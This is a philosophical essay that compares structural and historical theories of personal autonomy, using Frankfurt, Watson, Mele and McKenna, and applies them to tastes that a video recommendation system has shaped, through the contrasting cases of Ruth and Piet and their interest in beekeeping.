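# Historical and structural theories of autonomy, and how to judge preferences that an AI system has changed

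## The same preference with two different pasts

Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. Philosophers apply the idea both to whole persons and to single desires or values, and someone can be autonomous as a person without being autonomous in every desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, some of whom cannot control their smoking even though they are autonomous people in general. Calling a desire autonomous means, roughly, that it is the person's own in the sense that matters for self-government, and that nothing outside her simply imposed it.

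Theories of autonomy differ on whether the past matters. On a structural account, a desire's autonomy depends only on the person's present psychology, such as whether she endorses the desire and whether it fits with her other desires. On a historical account, it also depends on how she came to have the desire. The modern debate grew out of work by Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt around 1970, well before online recommendation systems began choosing what a website's users see next. Those systems have made the question practical, because anyone who wants AI to satisfy human preferences has to decide what to do about preferences that the AI itself has changed.

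Ruth and Piet use the same video platform, and in January neither cares about bees. Ruth asks the system why anyone would keep them, and it offers her a few long videos that argue for and against beekeeping, covering the honey, the cost, the stings and the winter losses. She watches them, compares what she has learned with what she wants from her free time, changes her mind twice and settles on beekeeping. Piet doesn't ask about bees, but he happens to pause a second or two longer at them than at other things, and for four months the system places a bee clip between everything else he watches. He never gives the matter any thought, and one day he finds that he likes bees very much.

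By May the two are alike. Each would choose an afternoon at the hives over nearly anything else. Each is glad to have this taste and would not take a pill to remove it, and it fits with their other commitments. Piet has even picked up the reasons. If a friend asks what is so good about beekeeping, he gives the same answers as Ruth, and he believes them.

It is hard to say what Piet lacks today that would make his taste less his own than Ruth's. He has the taste, approves of it and has reasons for it. Ruth's can still feel more her own, because she worked hers out and he merely ended up with his. But people get many of their tastes through exposure, from a parent's cooking or an older sister's records, and nobody thinks the worse of those tastes.

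Piet's story is simplified, but it has some basis in how real systems work. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out that companies build commercial recommendation systems to affect behaviour, such as getting users to click, buy or stay longer. Since behaviour also shapes preference, a system that aims only at clicks can end up changing what its users want. The article draws on earlier studies to call for research and reports no new experiment. It gives a reason to take cases like Piet's seriously, but little evidence of how common they are.

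### What the two sides disagree about

To state the dispute exactly, one needs a way of saying that two people are psychologically alike. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, supplies one. A person's internal condition at a time is everything that is true of her psychology at that time, leaving out any truth about how she came to be that way. Mele uses the notion to state a view about moral responsibility, but it serves equally well for autonomy. Let an attitude be any desire, preference, value or belief. Then:

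- Structural claim: if two people are in the same internal condition, the attitudes they share are equally autonomous.
- Historical claim: there could be two people in the same internal condition who share an attitude that is more autonomous in one of them than in the other.

The historical claim denies the structural one, so it is true if even one pair of people are alike now but differ in autonomy because of their pasts. It doesn't require that every difference in the past matter, and none of its defenders thinks so. For example, whether someone's love of bees is her own doesn't depend on the day of the week it began. Much of the literature consists of strange stories because one convincing case would refute the structural claim, and defenders of that claim must therefore answer each case.

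Mele's proviso about leaving out the past also affects how closely Ruth and Piet match. Ruth remembers weighing the arguments. Strictly speaking, that is a truth about her past, because nobody can remember doing what she never did. Her internal condition includes only her seeming to remember it. For a perfect match, Piet would have to seem to remember it too, but he actually remembers a lot of scrolling. Philosophers avoid this problem by stipulating either that the second person has false memories or that the two need to match only in the respects that structural theorists care about, such as how strong a desire is, whether the person endorses it and how well it fits with her other attitudes. Ruth and Piet match in the second way, which is less demanding, so a structural theorist is entitled to look for a remaining difference between them in the present that would explain why Piet's case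 seems worse.

Structural theorists can still take an interest in the past. If a friend of Piet's learns about the four months of clips, she has good reason to suspect that his enthusiasm is shallow and will not survive a wet summer. For a structural theorist, the past matters only as evidence of a flaw like this in the person's present psychology. If there is no such flaw, the past has no bearing on whether the attitude is autonomous. For historical theorists, the past is also part of what makes the attitude autonomous or not. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with a comparison. Weight and shape are snapshot properties, which an object has however it came by them. Being a sunburn or a genuine dollar bill depends on the past, since a burn that the sun did not cause is not a sunburn and a perfect forgery is still a forgery.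 The comparison does not favour either theory, because they disagree about whether autonomy is more like weight or more like being a genuine dollar bill.

Some philosophers think that a person's history affects only how autonomous or responsible she is, not whether she is so at all. Cyr defends such a view of moral responsibility in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. He holds that a person's present psychology settles whether she is responsible, while luck in how she acquired her character makes her less responsible. Cyr counts this as a kind of structuralism. The corresponding view of autonomy would be that Piet's taste is his own, but less so than Ruth's. By the definitions above that is a historical account, because it denies that the two tastes are equally autonomous. The label matters little, as long as it is clear that a historical theorist need not deny that Piet's love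 of bees is his own.

### Autonomy, responsibility and wrongdoing

Suppose Ruth and Piet each spend the money for a daughter's school trip on beehives. We can ask at least three questions about Piet. Is his taste for beekeeping autonomous? Is he morally responsible for spending the money? Did the people who run the platform do wrong? Scholars often conflate these questions, but the answers can differ.

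One can hold Piet responsible and still doubt that the taste that moved him is fully his own. Fischer (2010), in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, explains that on one central reading, to be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target for attitudes such as gratitude, resentment and indignation. Piet's daughter may well resent him, and it would be odd to tell her that she is mistaken, since he knew what the money was for and could have waited a year.

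How to judge the platform's conduct is a separate question. If a fault in the ranking software had produced the four months of clips, without anyone designing them, Piet's taste would have the same strength and almost the same past, but there might be nobody to accuse. If the company had instead tried to influence him by stealth, and he had noticed in the first week and laughed, the company would have behaved badly, but his tastes would be as much his own as before. A judgement about the influencer depends on things like intention, knowledge and the available alternatives, which may leave no trace in the person influenced.

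A company can be held responsible for choosing a particular influence on people's tastes for a particular effect, even though some influence is unavoidable because any recommendation system has to put something at the top of the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the same excuse, that influence is unavoidable, as people offer it for "nudges", small changes in how a choice looks that steer people without forcing them. The reply there is that Jones is bound to bump into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but it doesn't follow that he may bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, and they ask which methods of change people would themselves prefer. Those are mostly questions about whoever does the influencing,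 and answering them does not yet settle whether Piet, as he is now, governs himself when he goes out to the hives.

### Why the cases come from the free will debate

Most of the detailed cases of people with the same psychology and different pasts come from a debate about free will. Determinism is roughly the claim that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that incompatibilists believe determinism would rule out free will. Compatibilists think a person could act freely even if the state of the world before her birth already settled what she would do. Philosophers usually assume that only a free agent can be morally responsible, so the debate is as much about responsibility as about freedom.

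Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if prior causes determined it, so they need to explain what makes it free. Many appeal to the agent's psychology. She acts freely if, for example, she acts on a desire that she wants to be moved by. Opponents respond with a manipulation argument. They describe someone who meets every such condition because a team of neuroscientists arranged it overnight, and they claim that she is neither free nor responsible. They then ask why a person should be free if genes and upbringing produced her psychology in a determined world. Writers on autonomy use the same kind of case to test structural accounts, because the victim's present psychology is in perfect order but her past is appalling.

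Applying this case to autonomy needs care, because its verdict is about responsibility. Even Frankfurt's blunt denial that history matters is limited in this way. He wrote in 2002, in a sentence Mele quotes, that when a person wholeheartedly does what he wants, "it really does not matter how he got that way", but the claim covers only the person's moral responsibility for what he does. Fischer thinks that writers on these topics, Frankfurt included, have slid from one subject to the other, which he calls "mission creep". He holds that moral responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. His main evidence is weakness of will. Someone who eats cake while judging that she should not is responsible for eating it, but it is much less clear that she is governing herself.

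If Fischer is right, a manipulated woman who is not responsible for an act did not perform it autonomously, but if she is responsible, nothing follows about her autonomy. Not everyone accepts even the first inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) starts from the idea that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, so she may act autonomously, do wrong and not be to blame. This does not directly contradict Fischer, who distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. Still, a person who cannot see moral distinctions at all is a poor target for resentment, and if she can still be autonomous, the inference from "not responsible" to "not autonomous" fails as well.

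Some cases from the debate about responsibility are more relevant to autonomy than others. Ishtiyaque Haji, a compatibilist whose theory the supplement on compatibilism describes, thinks that a manipulated agent may have all the control that responsibility requires, but is not responsible because her values are not her own. Anyone who reads the cases as Haji does has already made a judgement about autonomy and inferred the conclusion about responsibility from it. A case therefore bears on autonomy if its victim seems not to be responsible because her values are not her own, but it may not if the reason is that she could not have resisted or did not know what she was doing.

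Piet's case also differs from the overnight victim's in scale. In the free will debate, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states by extraordinary means, such as brain surgery or magic. The encyclopedia's article on manipulation calls this global manipulation, distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation such as guilt trips, flattery and peer pressure, and reports that few people have explored how the two are related. Piet knowingly acquired one taste over four months and kept all his other values. Someone who is sure about the overnight victim can consistently be unsure about him.

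### A causal graph with three variables

It is easier to describe how Ruth's and Piet's pasts differ than to decide whether the difference matters, which is a philosophical question. The technical proposals for AI systems describe such differences with causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The beekeepers' graph needs only three variables: the feed (what the system shows), reasoning (how the user weighs the reasons for and against) and taste (how much the user likes beekeeping). One arrow runs from feed to reasoning, one from reasoning to taste, and one straight from feed to taste.

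A path is a route that follows the arrows, and two paths lead from feed to taste. The longer one goes through reasoning, so reasoning is a mediator, a variable that passes on the influence of one variable to another. Ruth's videos affected her taste along that path, by giving her something to weigh. Piet's clips affected his along the direct arrow. Philosophers call it bypassing when something changes a person's attitude without going through her capacities to assess and control her attitudes. In the graph, bypassing is influence along a path that does not go through reasoning.

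An intervention sets a variable by hand, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. Suppose the platform's staff notice that people who see many bee clips tend to like bees. This is weak evidence that the clips change tastes, because the system already shows bee clips to people who like bees. So the staff toss a coin for each user, show the clips to one group and not the other, and compare tastes four months later. Because the coin has replaced the usual causes of the feed, any difference between two large groups is due to the clips. However, that difference combines the effects of both paths. To separate them, one would need to change the feed while holding each user's reasoning at what it would have been without the clips. Any remaining change in taste would have come by the direct arrow. That accounts for nearly all of Piet's change and nearly none of Ruth's, and one can calculate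 the shares once the arrows have been given numbers. This step is hard with real people because no one can directly set how much a user deliberates, so any estimate has to rely on assumptions about how the variables interact.

Real cases also contain loops, which this graph leaves out. Franklin and colleagues draw a diagram in which preference and behaviour shape each other, as happened when Piet paused at a bee, saw more bees and paused for longer. The usual remedy is to give each moment its own variable, so that Monday's taste influences Tuesday's clicks, which influence Wednesday's taste.

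The choice of variables deserves more scrutiny than it tends to get, because it determines whether an influence counts as direct. If we leave out reasoning, Ruth and Piet have the same graph, with a single arrow from feed to taste. If we add a variable such as familiarity, the clips raise familiarity, which raises liking, so Piet's "direct" influence also has a mediator. If there is anything wrong with Piet's path, then, it must be that familiarity is the wrong sort of thing for a taste to come from and reasoning is the right sort, not that the path is direct. The arrows in the graph don't show that difference.

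## Structural accounts: present endorsement and coherence

A structural theorist can accept that reasoning is the right sort of source for a taste and still say that Piet's taste is as much his own as Ruth's, because ownership depends on how the taste now relates to the rest of his mind. The best-known account of this relation comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

### Three addicts

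In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) notes that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. People don't act on many of their first-order desires, so Frankfurt uses "will" to mean only the desire that actually moves someone to act, or would move her if she acted. He calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition.

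Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving the drug was like. He wants to have the craving but doesn't want it to move him to take the drug, so he may sensibly lock the drug away before the craving begins.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug.

- The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to prevail, and it never does.
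- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and he may be very clever about getting hold of the drug, but he doesn't care which desire prevails. Frankfurt calls any agent without second-order volitions a wanton, and he includes animals and very young children.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to revive it.

Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict shows why a theory of autonomy might include second-order volitions. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. Both desires are literally his, since nobody else has them. But by forming a second-order volition, Frankfurt writes, he "makes one of them more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can then meaningfully say that the force driving him to take the drug is not his.

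The willing addict is a harder case, and Frankfurt gives two verdicts on him. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Yet he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, since the craving also moves him because he wants it to. T. M. Scanlon explains the first verdict by saying that it is only a coincidence that the addict acts on a desire he wants to act on.

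It isn't obvious which verdict to carry over to autonomy. If a taste is Piet's own whenever he wants it to move him, his love of bees qualifies. If he must also be able to have a different will should he want one, we need to know whether his love of bees would stop moving him if he wanted it to stop. Both questions are about Piet in May, so we can answer them without knowing what the feed showed him in February. It also doesn't matter that he never thought about it, since Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and live up to them without effort or reflection.

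In a 1971 footnote, Frankfurt considers a case of manipulation in which someone else has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He concludes that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment, each fully responsible for turning it on. The manipulator in this case produces only the addiction, and Frankfurt does not say where the addict's delight in it came from.

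### Why stop at the second order?

Gary Watson soon objected to this theory in *Free Agency* (1975), pointing out that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. If someone's first-order desires conflict, a second-order desire adds one more desire to the conflict, and it isn't clear why that one should represent the person any more than the others do. She might be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them prevails. A third-order desire would not help, because the same question arises about it, which leads to an infinite regress of higher-order desires.

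Frankfurt's 1971 answer to this regress was that a person can commit herself so decisively to a first-order desire that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants, without reservation, to be motivated by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Watson thinks this answer either is arbitrary or gives up the theory. If "decisive" means only that the person refuses to consider higher-order desires, her refusal does not settle whether the desire is her own. If decisive commitment is what makes the desire her own, the orders of desire are unnecessary, and she could just as well commit herself directly to a course of action.

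Frankfurt spent much of his later career on this problem. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters reports that Frankfurt replied to Watson in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" and conceded a fault in his earlier account of decisive commitment. His new account uses a comparison with arithmetic (also discussed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the sum forever, but at some point she reasonably settles on an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on compatibilism, the new account holds that a person identifies with a desire when she has an unopposed higher-order volition to act on it and judges that further deliberation would not change her mind. The regress stops because she has a reason to think that continuing would make no difference.

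This version is too permissive. The supplement describes an addict who has given up the struggle and resigned herself. She no longer opposes the craving and doesn't expect thinking about it to change anything, but she hardly stands behind it. In 1994 Frankfurt therefore added that identification must be active. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she takes it up as her own, rather than just finding it unopposed in herself. By 2002 he also required, in a passage Mele quotes, that the person's desires and attitudes be "relatively well integrated into his general psychic condition", or else they are "not genuinely his". A man's sudden wish to join a cult would fail this requirement if all his other attitudes were against it, however warmly he felt about it at the time.

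The MIT OpenCourseWare notes stress that, in the later work, identifying with a desire means accepting it rather than approving of it, and people can accept a desire they think trivial or even bad. "Endorsement", the usual word in this debate, can therefore mislead. Piet can identify with his taste for beekeeping without thinking beekeeping admirable, as long as he accepts the taste as part of himself and is not at odds with it.

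Peeters thinks that Frankfurt's amendments, the notions of identification and satisfaction (roughly, having no wish to change how one is), stop the regress, although he denies that they are enough for personhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on personal autonomy gives a reason to doubt that they stop it. It argues that people can distance themselves in thought from any part of their own minds, so the regress can end only at an attitude from which nobody could be alienated. The only plausible candidate is the desire to govern oneself. But that desire lies behind everything a self-governing agent does, even when she fails to govern herself, so it can't distinguish her self-governed actions from the rest.

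### Measuring desires against values

Watson's own theory starts from a distinction between wanting and valuing, which he takes from Plato. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any good in doing these things. They give their urges no weight, rather than a small weight that other considerations outweigh.

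For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. These values form her valuational system, which combines with her factual beliefs to yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her. She is a free agent to the extent that she can act on her values, and an act is unfree when her motivation prevails against them. Kleptomaniacs are unfree on this view because their desire to steal operates independently of their judgement.

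Watson thinks a person's values can represent her point of view in a way that higher-order desires cannot, because nobody can step back from all her values at once. She can reject some, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. According to the supplement, the philosopher J. David Velleman objected that Watson's question to Frankfurt applies to Watson too: why should a person's value judgements represent her point of view, when she can feel estranged from those as well? Watson can answer that a person who rejects a value judgement no longer holds it. That seems right for rejection, but less so for the milder estrangement of someone who still judges that she ought to be ambitious but has begun to find the judgement oddly foreign.

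Watson comes close to a historical view when he describes a man whose upbringing taught him to avoid divorce in all cases, and who still shrinks from it although he now sees no justification for staying married. Watson concludes that wanting something as a result of acculturation is not the same as valuing it. But the man's aversion is disqualified because it persists independently of his present judgement, not because of his upbringing. If he still judged that divorce was wrong, having learned this as a child would not count against the aversion.

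Piet does well on this test too, provided that he still thinks beekeeping worthwhile when he isn't craving it. Watson warns that some desires make a person think a thing worthwhile only while she craves it. If Piet thinks well of beekeeping only in the hour after a clip, he doesn't value it.

### Why the past might not matter

In a passage from 1988 that Mele quotes, Frankfurt holds that when a person identifies with the springs of his actions, the causes of both the actions and the identifications are "irrelevant" to whether he acts freely or is morally responsible. His claim therefore covers cases where someone else has produced both the desire and the person's acceptance of it, which the 1971 footnote left open.

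On this view, freedom and responsibility are snapshot properties, like weight. A snapshot property can concern how something would behave. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, regardless of who made it or when. Similarly, it is a fact about Piet now that he would refuse a pill to remove his taste, even if nobody ever offers him one.

Structural accounts based on plans are harder to classify. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a person's policies for running her life speak for her, partly because they connect what she does at different times. According to the supplement, this commits Bratman to a historical view, since a manipulator who cut the connections between someone's present and her past would have damaged her agency. A theorist can avoid that result by requiring only that she now has plans that extend into the future. The more a theory relies on actual continuity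 with the past, the less structural it is.

There are good reasons to ignore the past. Frankfurt's main argument, from 2002, is that all of us are "inevitably fashioned and sustained" by circumstances we do not control. Circumstances such as a war or a long illness can change a person radically, and she is still responsible for what she does afterwards. On Frankfurt's view, a manipulator who gives somebody a new character is another such circumstance, and it makes no difference whether the causes are natural forces or another person's designs.

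Frankfurt's argument establishes less than he wants. It shows that not having chosen the causes of one's character does not by itself stop that character from being one's own, since otherwise nobody would have a character of her own. But a historical theorist can accept this and still object to particular kinds of cause, such as those that bypass a person's capacity to assess what she is acquiring. Some unchosen causes are harmless, but it does not follow that all of them are. Frankfurt's argument works better as a challenge to the historical theorist to say which causes are harmful and why.

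Structural accounts are also easier to apply. To find out whether Piet's taste is his own, we can talk to him, without reconstructing four months of viewing or deciding which clip had which effect. For most people's tastes, no record exists that would let us reconstruct their history. Frankfurt and Watson both acknowledge that talking to people has limits as a method. People deceive themselves and have unconscious desires, so Piet's answers are evidence of his state of mind but do not settle the matter. Still, evidence about someone's present mind is usually easier to get than evidence about how it came to be that way, and historical theorists need both.

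The main appeal of structural accounts is probably that they respect what people now care about. If we told Piet that his love of bees does not count because of where it came from, he might reply that he is the one who gets up at six to look at the hives, and that nobody asked where his love of his children came from. Love is a problem for the view that attitudes become our own through reasoning, because few people reason their way into loving someone, and many would think less of a love that began that way. Frankfurt (2005) names reason and the ability to love as the two features of human nature that give us our decisive motivations and constrain us.

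Even so, we can respect Piet without judging him autonomous. We could think it wrong to interfere with his taste, now that he has it, and still hold that it is less his own than Ruth's taste is hers. Similarly, we may owe it to a person to leave her religion alone even if her parents never let her consider another.

### Installing the endorsement as well

The most serious objection to structural accounts is that whoever can install a desire can also install its endorsement. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man the desire to hand over his savings. At first the man rejects the desire, as the unwilling addict rejects his craving, and a structural theorist can explain why it isn't his. The hypnotist then adds a second-order volition in its favour. If the theorist requires wholeheartedness, the hypnotist removes the man's doubts, and if she requires integration, he adjusts the man's other attitudes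 until the desire fits. The article on personal autonomy adds that a manipulator could even make each of the victim's endorsements highly responsive to reasons.

The objection applies to every structural account. Such accounts define autonomy by a person's present psychological conditions, and another person could, in principle, bring about all of those conditions. Adding a condition gives the hypnotist more to induce but does not make the manipulation impossible.

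How much longer depends on the case. Most attempts to implant an attitude are crude, and the result will clash with the victim's other attitudes, so Frankfurt's integration requirement lets structural accounts give the right verdict. To make a large change that passes the test, a manipulator has to alter many other attitudes too, and at some point one may wonder whether the victim is still the same person. But a liking for bees conflicts with almost nothing, so Piet's other attitudes could stay as they were. The requirement therefore offers the least protection against the small, peripheral changes that a recommendation system is most likely to cause.

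### McKenna's defence, and its price

Frankfurt accepted the conclusion that the thoroughly manipulated person is responsible, a response philosophers call a hard-line reply. Michael McKenna has defended this side of the debate in more detail, although he does not think Frankfurt's particular conditions are enough for responsibility. He aims to show that nonhistorical compatibilism has not been ruled out, whatever the right present conditions turn out to be.

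McKenna first limits what a structural view has to claim. In Mele's example, a drunk driver accidentally kills a pedestrian, and the driver's responsibility traces back to earlier acts. Everyone can accept that the past matters there. The dispute is about acts for which a person is directly responsible, meaning that her responsibility does not come wholly from something she did before.

He then asks us to imagine Suzie Instant, who comes into existence as an adult with the complete psychology of an ordinary woman, including apparent memories of a life. Philosophers call such beings instant agents. Most of what she believes about her past is false, through no fault of hers, and that might excuse some of what she does. So we should pick an act to which those false beliefs are irrelevant, such as keeping a wallet she sees a stranger drop.

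McKenna compares Suzie Instant with Suzie Normal, an ordinary woman in a determined world. Compatibilists accept that Suzie Normal can be responsible for keeping a wallet, although events before her birth settled that she would. Suzie Instant's character formed in a moment instead of thirty years, but it also comes from events outside her control. A compatibilist can't object that she did not choose its ultimate causes, because Suzie Normal did not choose hers either. If Suzie Instant is responsible, then a woman whose values someone replaced overnight, as in the cases that Mele uses against Frankfurt, seems to be responsible as well. Like Suzie Instant, she has a complete adult psychology but no past in which she formed these values.

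A historical compatibilist can reject either step. She can say that Suzie Normal, unlike her copy, helped shape her own character by trying things and regretting some of them. Or she can accept that Suzie Instant is responsible but deny that the manipulated woman is like her, because the manipulated woman had values of her own and somebody destroyed them. Mele cautiously favours the second response. He grants that an instant agent who could shed any of her values at will might be responsible from her first moment. McKenna replies that real adults can't do this, so such an agent is the wrong test case. Mele takes no position on beings who receive an exact copy of a normal adult's psychology.

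The remaining dispute is whether losing her earlier values can make a person's later ones less her own. A structural theorist can agree that the loss was terrible and that whoever caused it gravely wronged her. He will add that the wrong was done to the woman she used to be, and that it doesn't settle whose values she has now. McKenna's argument does not prove the structural theorist right, but it undermines the idea that the manipulated woman's case obviously refutes his view.

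Many readers will still find it obvious that she is not responsible. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, McKenna (2021) suggests that defenders of a nonhistorical view such as Frankfurt's may not find this obvious because they have a different conception of moral responsibility. McKenna also questions what role intuitions should play in such thought experiments.

Frankfurt's wording lends the suggestion some support. He writes of attitudes that are "unequivocally attributable" to a person, and of taking responsibility for actions by identifying with their springs. He seems to be asking whether an act expresses who someone is. Fischer, on the reading he works from, asks whether resentment or gratitude towards the person would be appropriate, and her past much more plausibly bears on that. If the two sides are asking different questions, both may be right. But this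 helps less with autonomy than with responsibility. Whether an attitude expresses who someone is lies very close to whether it is her own, and on that question Ruth and Piet would still have to receive the same verdict.

One difficulty with accepting that they are equal is that even sympathetic philosophers feel a strong reaction against it. In 1987 Watson discussed Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys and whose life had been an almost unbroken record of abuse, youth detention and prison. According to the supplement, Watson avoided suggesting that this past had left Harris incapable of responsible action, but saw it as a reason for ambivalence about blaming him. A structural theorist has to attribute such ambivalence to some present impairment or explain it away.

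The other part is practical. A structural theorist can condemn the platform's conduct and doubt that Piet's taste will last. But if the taste is wholehearted and well integrated, he can't say that Piet governs himself any less because of how he acquired it. If the platform's designers adopted this account as their only standard and set out to give users what they wholeheartedly want, they could meet it equally well by finding people who already love bees or by causing people to love them.

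## Historical accounts: how the attitude was produced

Historical theorists think there is a lasting difference between someone who already loved bees and someone whom a company caused to love them, even if the two now think and feel alike. Much of their case rests on stories in which a person's values change overnight. The most discussed are about Chuck and Sally and come from Alfred Mele, who has defended a historical view since the 1990s.

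### Chuck and Sally

In one thought experiment, Chuck enjoys killing people, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man, Don. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholeheartedly behind it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted. He kept torturing animals and mercilessly bullied vulnerable people, and the strategy worked. Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, recounts an earlier version in which Chuck aims to reject conventional morality, which he regards as an invention of weaklings, and his cruel acts harden his heart.

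When Sally went to bed last night, she was an exceptionally kind and gentle woman. She too had shaped her own character. As a teenager she came to see herself, with some justification, as self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel, and she worked hard to change. By last night her character left no room for even a desire to do anyone serious harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists who had discovered what motivates Chuck erased her competing values and implanted his, without changing her memory. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant, and the desire surprises her. She thinks it over, judges correctly that it fits her values, sees no good reason to refrain if she can get away with it, makes a plan, and kills him that afternoon. Cyr, in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, also quotes the end of the story, in which the psychologists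 undo everything they did to her when she falls asleep again.

Mele builds the pair so that their present psychology can't explain any difference between them. The psychologists made sure that Sally has no reservations about her desire and that it is well integrated with her other attitudes. She can recognise reasons and deliberate about as well as Chuck can. Their memories differ, as Ruth's and Piet's do, but the psychologists could have removed that difference by giving Sally false memories, and it would be odd if deceiving her further made the killing more her own.

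Mele judges that Chuck is morally responsible for killing Don and that Sally is not morally responsible for killing George. According to Cyr, most participants in some experiments on similar cases seem to agree. Mele explains his verdict on Sally with a list of facts that he thinks are jointly enough to support it. Until last night, her character was so good that killing George was not an option for her, and she was responsible, to a significant extent, for having that character. The other facts concern how she acquired that character, the values and abilities she has now, and what led to the killing. This is more a list than an explanation. We could not tell from it whether Sally would be responsible if she had been only fairly kind, or had been born kind and never had to work at it.

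One can also reach Mele's verdict on Sally without mentioning her past. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* discusses the view that responsibility requires, roughly, the ability to act rightly for the right reasons. Sally plausibly woke up without that ability, so on this view she is not responsible. But Mele also describes the reverse case, in which the manipulators make Chuck like Sally and he does charitable deeds that would have been unthinkable to him the day before. Chuck now has the ability, and some who hold this view say that he deserves praise. Many people judge that he deserves no more credit than Sally deserves blame, and a historical view can account for that judgement where the ability view cannot.

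The argument doesn't depend on cases about killers or saints. In a story based on one in Mele's 1995 book, *Autonomous Agents*, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out why Ann is so productive, and then brainwashers to instil Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and remove whatever competes with it. Beth now works late and is glad to. She has lost no moral ability, and her new life harms nobody. It is still natural to say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's is really the dean's. Because this judgement is about whose values they are, Beth's case is a better guide to Piet's than Sally's is.

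### The history that removes responsibility

Mele calls his view externalism about direct moral responsibility. He holds that people are sometimes directly responsible for an act partly because of how they came to be in the internal condition that produced it. In such cases, they could have reached the same condition by another route and acted in the same way without being responsible. On this view, Chuck is responsible for killing Don partly because he became what he is through years of his own cruelty. If psychologists had put him in exactly that condition last night, after a blameless life, he would still have killed Don but would not have been responsible.

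Mele says "sometimes" because he thinks some people's histories could never excuse them. Cyr describes Mele's example of Mabel, who can immediately undo any change that manipulation makes in her mind. Because she could have reversed any such change, she is plausibly responsible for what she does.

To establish externalism, Mele needs only one kind of history that removes responsibility. He describes it in a condition that he labels NFMR. In it, "values" has a thin sense: to value something is to be motivated towards it and to believe it good. A person does not perform an act freely, and is not morally responsible for it, if all of the following are true:

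1. For years, until manipulators changed him, his system of values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having that long-standing system of values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values, so that the act now attracts him.
4. The transformation ensures either that he can refrain only because of values that the manipulation has just produced, and that are radically unlike any he lost, or that his new values leave him with at least a "Luther-style" inability to refrain.

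Each clause narrows the condition towards people like Sally. Someone who was always close to violence, and whom a drug made violent, fails the clause about old values. Small children fail the clause about responsibility for those values, as does anyone who has only just come into existence. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, reports that Mele has suggested he could drop this clause and still have a sufficient condition. Mele keeps it because he finds the case against structural accounts strongest when the victim had made her own character.

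The clause about manipulation excludes people who arranged their own transformation and people whose values changed slowly or only a little. The last clause is about what the person could still have done. Martin Luther supposedly declared that he could do no other, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes such a remark to mean that the speaker, whose reason is unimpaired, sees the situation too clearly to act differently. Sally may be unable to spare George in this sense. Or she may be able to spare him, but only for the sake of some value she received overnight, such as the pleasure of killing someone else first. If an old value that could have stopped her had survived, such as her loyalty to George's sister, NFMR would not excuse her.

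Anyone who meets all four clauses of NFMR is not responsible, but someone who fails a clause may still lack responsibility for another reason. Piet fails nearly all of the clauses. Nothing in his old values ruled out wanting to keep bees, nobody transformed his whole system of values, and the change took four months. So we can't use NFMR to show whether his taste is his own, and we need the more general idea behind it.

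### Bypassing

That idea is bypassing, and it too goes back to *Autonomous Agents*. The publisher's description, on the National Humanities Center's page for the book, groups autonomy with free will, free choice and free action. The capacities that can be bypassed include those to assess one's values critically, endorse them and sustain them. The psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities because they never gave her anything she could consider and reject. De Marco stresses that bypassing concerns how an attitude arose, and that the person's mind can still play its usual part in what she does later, as when Sally deliberates carefully about George.

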